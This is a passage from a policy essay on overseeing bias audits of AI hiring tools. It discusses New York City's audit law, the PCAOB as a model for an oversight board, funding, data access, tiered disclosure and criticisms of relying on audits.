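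The department has since become more assertive in general. Sam Levine, who previously worked at the Federal Trade Commission, took over as commissioner around the start of 2026 and has more money and staff, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). It is unclear how much of this effort has gone into hiring tools. The department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* web page lets people report a missing audit, summary or notice, but has no register of audits. None of the promised changes affects what employers have to publish or which tools need an audit.

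### Who learned something from the audits

Job applicants learned the least from the audits. Few would find one, and those who did would see how the tool had treated earlier applicants, perhaps at other companies and for other jobs. They wouldn't learn whether human recruiters were any better, since employers don't have to publish the same figures for them. Wright and colleagues argue that job seekers can't make an informed choice without that comparison.

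The audits gave regulators leads that they mostly didn't follow. A low ratio based on a large sample is a good reason to ask an employer for its records. The department can't act on such a ratio because it enforces only the duties to audit, publish and notify. It passes complaints of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights, which could use the audits but would first have to find them on employers' websites.

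Researchers learned the most from the published audits, though mainly about auditing rather than bias. The published ratios can't show how biased New York's hiring tools are, because employers chose whether to publish them. But auditors had to count applicants with missing data, and Gerchick and colleagues used those counts to calculate how unreliable many of the ratios were. Readers would have had no reason to doubt a ratio of 0.91, for example, without the count of missing data.

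Nobody can tell whether the law has reduced discrimination. Wright and colleagues think its best effect may be to make employers consider whether they need such a tool. If an employer gives up its tool, however, its recruiters may be more or less fair than the software.

Wright and colleagues suggest that a better law could set a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one. But a minimum could backfire as long as employers can decide whether the law covers them. An employer that expected to fail could give the score slightly less weight and publish nothing. An employer with a fair tool and few applicants could also fail by chance. Wright and colleagues' other main proposal should therefore come first. It would make the law cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result.

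## The public body that oversees AI audits

New York City gave the oversight of its bias audits to a department that had no expertise in AI, no list of approved auditors and no register of their reports. A government that created an oversight body for the purpose could give it up to eight functions:

| Function | What the body would do about the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Setting criteria | Decide which groups an audit must compare and how to calculate the ratios |
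| Approving auditors | Test auditors' skills and check their ties to vendors |
| Assigning auditors | Choose who audits which vendor |
| Re-checking | Recalculate a sample of audits from the original records |
| Keeping a register | Publish every report in one place and keep the old ones |
| Inspecting | Audit the tool with its own staff |
| Hearing complaints | Take evidence from applicants, employees and outside researchers |
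| Imposing penalties | Fine the vendor or the employer, or suspend the auditor |

### Which functions conflict

An institution that held all eight would often have to judge its own work. If its staff audited hiring tools, nobody would re-check their audits, and they would also review private auditors who do the same job. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore ban the body that approves auditors from conducting audits. If the body both set the criteria and reported how many vendors met them, it could improve its record by relaxing the criteria. If it chose the auditor for each vendor, it might favour auditors who caused it no trouble.

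Letting the same officials investigate a vendor and decide on the fine is also risky, because people who have spent a year on a case are reluctant to conclude that nothing was wrong. American law now limits this combination. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) explains that in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) the Supreme Court moved certain penalty cases from agencies' own judges to juries in ordinary courts.

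Kalkar and colleagues would split oversight between several institutions. Legislators would decide which uses of AI need an audit, a standards body would write the criteria, and another body would approve auditors and review their work. The fund administrator that assigns and pays the auditors wouldn't see their findings, because seeing them might make it less impartial. In 2022, Raji and colleagues proposed a simpler system with one audit oversight board that would set the scope and standards of audits and discipline auditors who violate them.

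Separating oversight functions takes money and staff, and most of the institutions that Kalkar and colleagues describe don't exist yet. A body that discovers bad work also needs the power to suspend the auditor, so even Kalkar and colleagues give both functions to one body. For routine bias audits, where much of the work is counting, a single board is probably enough, as long as others conduct the original audits and a court decides contested fines.

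Licensing auditors is stricter than accrediting them, because licensing bars anyone from auditing without the state's permission, while accreditation means that a professional body vouches for auditors who meet its standards. Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation, because licensing tends to reduce the number of people offering a service, and several studies of accountants and dentists found that stricter licensing didn't improve results. A licensing law could also make it illegal for a journalist to test a hiring tool. Kalkar and colleagues would limit each approval to a defined category of work, so an auditor approved for classroom software couldn't automatically assess a company's hacking tools.

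### Regulators that inspect systems themselves

Direct inspection has worked best when the regulator had a specific law to enforce. Australia's competition regulator, which inspected Trivago's ranking algorithm, sued the company in 2018 for misleading consumers. It won in 2020, and in 2022 a court fined Trivago A$44.7 million.

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office investigated Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that collects photographs of people from the internet. It fined the company more than £7.5 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete British people's data. Clearview appealed, and in 2023 a tribunal ruled that the regulator had no jurisdiction. A higher tribunal reversed that decision in 2025.

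The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, views such cases more favourably than broad audits. The regulators were looking for a breach of a defined standard and could consider other evidence, such as executives' testimony.

But these cases took years. Four years passed between the Trivago lawsuit and the fine, and a vendor could replace its hiring model many times in that period. The cases show that regulators can inspect algorithms, but neither concerned discrimination, so they don't show that regulators find bias. Regulators may also use their inspection powers poorly. Raji and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has largely relied on companies' own tests of AI medical devices, and that those tests use limited data from the past.

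To do better, a regulator needs three kinds of evidence, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021). For the hiring tool, these would be the employer's policy on who gets an interview, the process its recruiters actually follow, and the outcomes for applicants. The regulator also needs explicit legal authority to use methods such as automated test accounts, and specialists who can analyse the data collected.

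Inspectors should not always announce their visits. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients rated the wards cleaner during inspection periods. Research on nursing homes found that unannounced visits gave better information about quality of care, though announced visits could be better for finding organisational problems.

### The board that supervises American accountants

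The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is the closest existing institution to the board that Raji and colleagues want. Congress created it in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to supervise the firms that audit public companies. It registers these firms, sets standards for their work, inspects them and disciplines them. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), it must inspect firms with at least 100 public-company clients every year and firms with fewer at least every three years. By law, it must also publish a report on each inspection.

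There is good evidence that inspections help. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which auditors subject to PCAOB inspection did better work than those the board wasn't allowed to inspect, who mostly audited foreign companies. Auditors in countries that kept the board out may also have differed in other ways. Another study found that inspections improved quality by driving weaker auditors out of the market.

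The board still found problems in 39% of the audits it inspected in 2024, down from nearly half in 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025). The rate for audits of brokerage firms was 66% in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rates for all audits are probably lower.

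Ho and Flook (2026) report in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* that the rate of serious deficiencies at the four largest firms fell from 20% in 2024 to 8% in 2025. People disagree about why. In *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), the Center for Audit Quality credits the firms with meaningful progress, but it represents the audit industry. The CLS article suggests that inspectors may be under pressure to go easy on the largest firms.

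The suspicion is reasonable given what else has happened to the board:

- It has had its leaders replaced and its budget reduced, according to Ellis (2026) in *PCAOB finally publishes first audit inspection reports of Canadian accounting firms*.
- Its enforcement and penalties fell steeply in 2025, as Cox, Byrd and Rogers (2026) report in *Where PCAOB Goes Next After A Year Of Uncertainty*.
- It has proposed dropping a rule that the largest auditors must have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

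On the other hand, the largest firms' rate had already fallen before 2025, and preliminary findings that year also suggested an improvement. Outsiders can't settle the question, because the PCAOB chooses the audits, inspects them and publishes the results. An AI oversight body could reduce this doubt by having someone else repeat a random sample of its reviews. Kalkar and colleagues suggest testing auditors by inserting simulated cases into their ordinary work, and the same method would work on the oversight body's own inspectors.

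### Audit offices that examine government algorithms

Most countries have a national audit office that checks how the government spends money and runs its programmes. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by Dutch public bodies and found that six did not meet the court's basic requirements. The police used one of the six to predict where crimes would happen and had not checked it for bias.

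American states have similar offices. The New York State Comptroller, whose staff found the violations that New York City had missed in its hiring audits, also examined how city agencies govern their use of AI. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the city had only partly carried out the comptroller's 2023 recommendations. It had defined AI, set up a steering committee and begun assessing risks, but it still had no complete list of its AI tools, no consistent standards and no formal way for the public to raise concerns. City law required a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026. By early September the city had budgeted for six positions but announced nothing further about the office's work.

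Audit offices can usually recommend changes but not order them, so an agency can take three years over a recommendation without penalty. They can also have trouble getting data that contractors control. Michigan's unemployment agency depended on an outside developer to answer data requests about its algorithmic system. When the state's auditor general asked for data, the agency didn't provide credible, complete and timely records, according to research that Kalkar and colleagues cite.

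An audit office could examine the hiring tool only if a public employer used it. But it could also audit the oversight body, as New York's comptroller did when reviewing the city's enforcement. A government should therefore have an audit office whichever of the other two models it chooses.

### One central body or several regulators

A central body could pool scarce specialists and notice when the same model causes problems in hiring, lending and housing. It could also spare companies some contradictory demands. The DRCF acknowledges that a company may have to satisfy several regulators, whose approaches to auditing will need to complement each other.

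Sector regulators know their industries and already have laws to enforce. Raji and colleagues advise auditors to ask whether an advertising platform violates a particular part of the Fair Housing Act rather than whether it is biased, and a housing regulator is well placed to frame that question. But a sector regulator can stop pursuing an issue, as the EEOC did with disparate impact.

A sensible compromise is for a central body to supervise auditors, keep the register and lend out its specialists, while sector regulators enforce their own laws. If a sector regulator refuses to act on a bad audit, it should have to publish its reasons.

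### Funding and staff

A levy on companies spares taxpayers and makes the body less dependent on a yearly vote in the legislature. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's review of their products. The main objection is that a regulator may come to treat the companies that pay it as customers.

A levy also gives only limited political protection. Companies pay for the PCAOB, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve its budget. The $350 million that the board wants for 2027 still needed that approval in November, according to Umesh (2026) in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*. Voters can more easily control a budget from general taxation, but legislators may create duties without funding them, as happened in New York.

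The US government and the motor industry jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. Separate committees oversee and review its research independently of the sponsors. A similar arrangement could work for AI audits, preferably with a levy set by a statutory formula so that neither companies nor officials can easily cut it.

The body also needs enough staff. The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, an American bill, would have given the Federal Trade Commission 75 new positions. Staff also need to apply the rules consistently. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent.

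Government salaries may be too low to attract specialists whom AI companies also want to hire. Higher pay is harder to defend to taxpayers, and some recruits would still leave for industry. But a body that can't afford its own specialists will have to rely on explanations from the companies it oversees.

### Power to compel data

Without the power to compel companies to hand over data, the body could only re-check the records they chose to provide. This power should cover vendors as well as employers, since employers often don't hold the records.

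Companies can object that a public body holding many vendors' models and millions of CVs would attract hackers. This is a good argument against collecting everything in one place, but not against inspection. NIST tests facial recognition through a special interface, so it can measure a product's accuracy without exposing the model.

Kalkar and colleagues would require a company that objects to a request to propose an alternative, and would let an independent arbitrator decide. If the evidence is still missing, the auditor could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion. Without that option, a vendor might pass by withholding the records that would have made it fail.

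### Protection from capture

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* ended the limits Congress had placed on the president's power to dismiss the heads of some federal agencies. Supporters of presidential control can say that voters now know whom to blame for what an agency does. Caputo agrees that agencies have become hard to hold to account, but argues that the Court's recent decisions weaken expert government just as advanced AI makes it more necessary.

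The president would have less control over a non-profit body. ABET, a non-profit that accredits engineering degrees, publishes its criteria, reassesses programmes periodically and has a formal appeals procedure. But a body that draws its experts from the industry it oversees could come to share the industry's views.

Duties written into law are more likely to survive a change of leadership than voluntary ones. The PCAOB still publishes its inspection reports because the law requires it to. By contrast, it planned in August 2026 to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026). The law creating an AI oversight body should therefore require it to re-check a minimum number of audits each year, choose some of them at random and publish the results.

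### Civil society and appeals

Advocacy groups could have seats on the body's board or a right to petition it. Board members see confidential material and can influence priorities early, but they may have to keep silent about what they learn, and the other members can outvote them. The AI Now Institute warns that people can mistake this kind of participation for democratic control.

A petition right would let a group submit evidence about a hiring tool, and the body would have to investigate or explain in writing why not. Raji and colleagues propose a national system for reporting algorithmic harms, and they cite evidence that complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes did in later inspections. But they note that residents of poor and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to complain about street conditions. A petition right is probably worth more than a seat because it lets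 an organisation gather evidence from many people who would never have complained individually. Rivals might use petitions to harass a vendor, so the body should be able to dismiss weak ones quickly.

The audited organisation also needs a right of appeal, since a mistaken finding could ruin a small vendor. But a large company can use appeals to delay. Kalkar and colleagues would send disputed findings to evaluators who had no part in the original audit, and keep unresolved disagreements visible in the record. A reasonable rule for the hiring tool would give the vendor two weeks to point out factual errors. The audit would then be published with the vendor's reply, and an appeal could postpone a fine but not publication.

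### Three levels of disclosure

Raji and colleagues propose a register of all audits, with summaries available to the public or to people who have been vetted. Kalkar and colleagues suggest more levels of access, with each recipient getting the information it needs for its own decisions. An employer, for instance, would learn how an AI tool treats its own applicants without seeing the vendor's trade secrets.

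Three levels would be enough for most bias audits. For the hiring tool, they could contain:

| | Public | Vetted researchers | Regulator only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rates | Whole percentages, impact ratios and approximate numbers for large groups | Finer figures for each employer, with noise added | Exact counts |
| Small groups | Which groups the auditor left out, and why | Results combined over several years, with noise added | Results at each employer |
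| Applicants whose sex or race is unknown | Roughly how many there were and what share the tool selected | The same figures for each type of job, with noise added | The underlying records |
| The tool | Vendor, version and purpose | Technical documents and supervised tests | The model and the logs of its decisions |
| The audit | Who did it, who paid, and what access the vendor refused | The auditor's methods and code | The unredacted report and any dispute over access |

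The public and researcher levels can't be designed separately, because a researcher could subtract the public figures from the more detailed ones. The body should plan the noise for both levels together. It should also check researchers' results before they publish, but only for privacy risks, and it should not be able to block a study for being critical.

People also disagree about who should count as a vetted researcher. Raji and colleagues would go further than the EU's Digital Services Act and include journalists, law firms and public interest groups, because academics tend to study what is new to their field, which may not be what affected communities need to know.

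The PCAOB also uses tiered disclosure. If it criticises a firm's quality controls, it keeps that part of the report confidential for 12 months and publishes it only if the firm hasn't fixed the problem. On September 1, 2026, it released further parts of two earlier reports for this reason (PCAOB, 2026). The threat of publication gives firms a strong reason to fix problems quickly. The same rule would suit faults in an AI auditor's procedures, but not an impact ratio of 0.6, because people who apply during those 12 months have an interest in knowing the ratio.

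The register should also include employers that don't use a covered tool. If every large employer had to file either an audit or a signed statement that it didn't need one, the public could tell an exempt employer from one that had published nothing.

### The case against relying on audits

The AI Now Institute argued in 2023 that audits could do harm even if they improved. An audit tests whether a system works as it should, which can distract people from asking whether anyone should use it at all. Companies often prefer audits to bans because they can treat an audit as a cost of doing business. And if the auditor finds no bias, the system looks legitimate.

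Clearview, for example, advertised that its product was 100% accurate for every demographic group, citing a testing method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Even if the claim was true, it did not address the complaint that Clearview had collected people's photographs without permission.

AI Now's other main objection is to who does the work. Legislators who give researchers access to data assume that plenty of researchers have the time, money and skills to use it. When legislators also ask affected communities to take part in audits, they ask the people with the fewest resources to help find faults in a company's product. The company can decide who counts as a researcher, or claim that a critical paper reveals trade secrets.

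Defenders of audits can reply that campaigns for bans often depend on audit evidence. Raji and colleagues credit outsiders' investigations with lawsuits, product recalls and voluntary moratoriums. Repeated audits also showed that Facebook was still discriminating in job and housing advertisements after saying it would stop. AI Now agrees that outsider audits such as Gender Shades have been pivotal for advocacy, so its criticism applies mainly to audits that companies control or that lawmakers use as a substitute for rules.

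The reply is weaker for systems that would be unethical to use even if they worked perfectly. The EU bans software that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Evidence that the software misreads men and women equally often wouldn't justify lifting the ban. Legislators should therefore decide which uses to ban before they require audits of the rest, and an auditor's approval should never count as permission to use a system.

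An oversight body could take over much of the burden that worries AI Now. It could inspect tools at random instead of waiting for complaints, and use the levy to pay community groups for their work. It could also fine companies that obstruct outside auditors, as the Ada Lovelace Institute recommends for online platforms. Without these measures, rejected applicants and the groups that help them would still have to find the evidence themselves.
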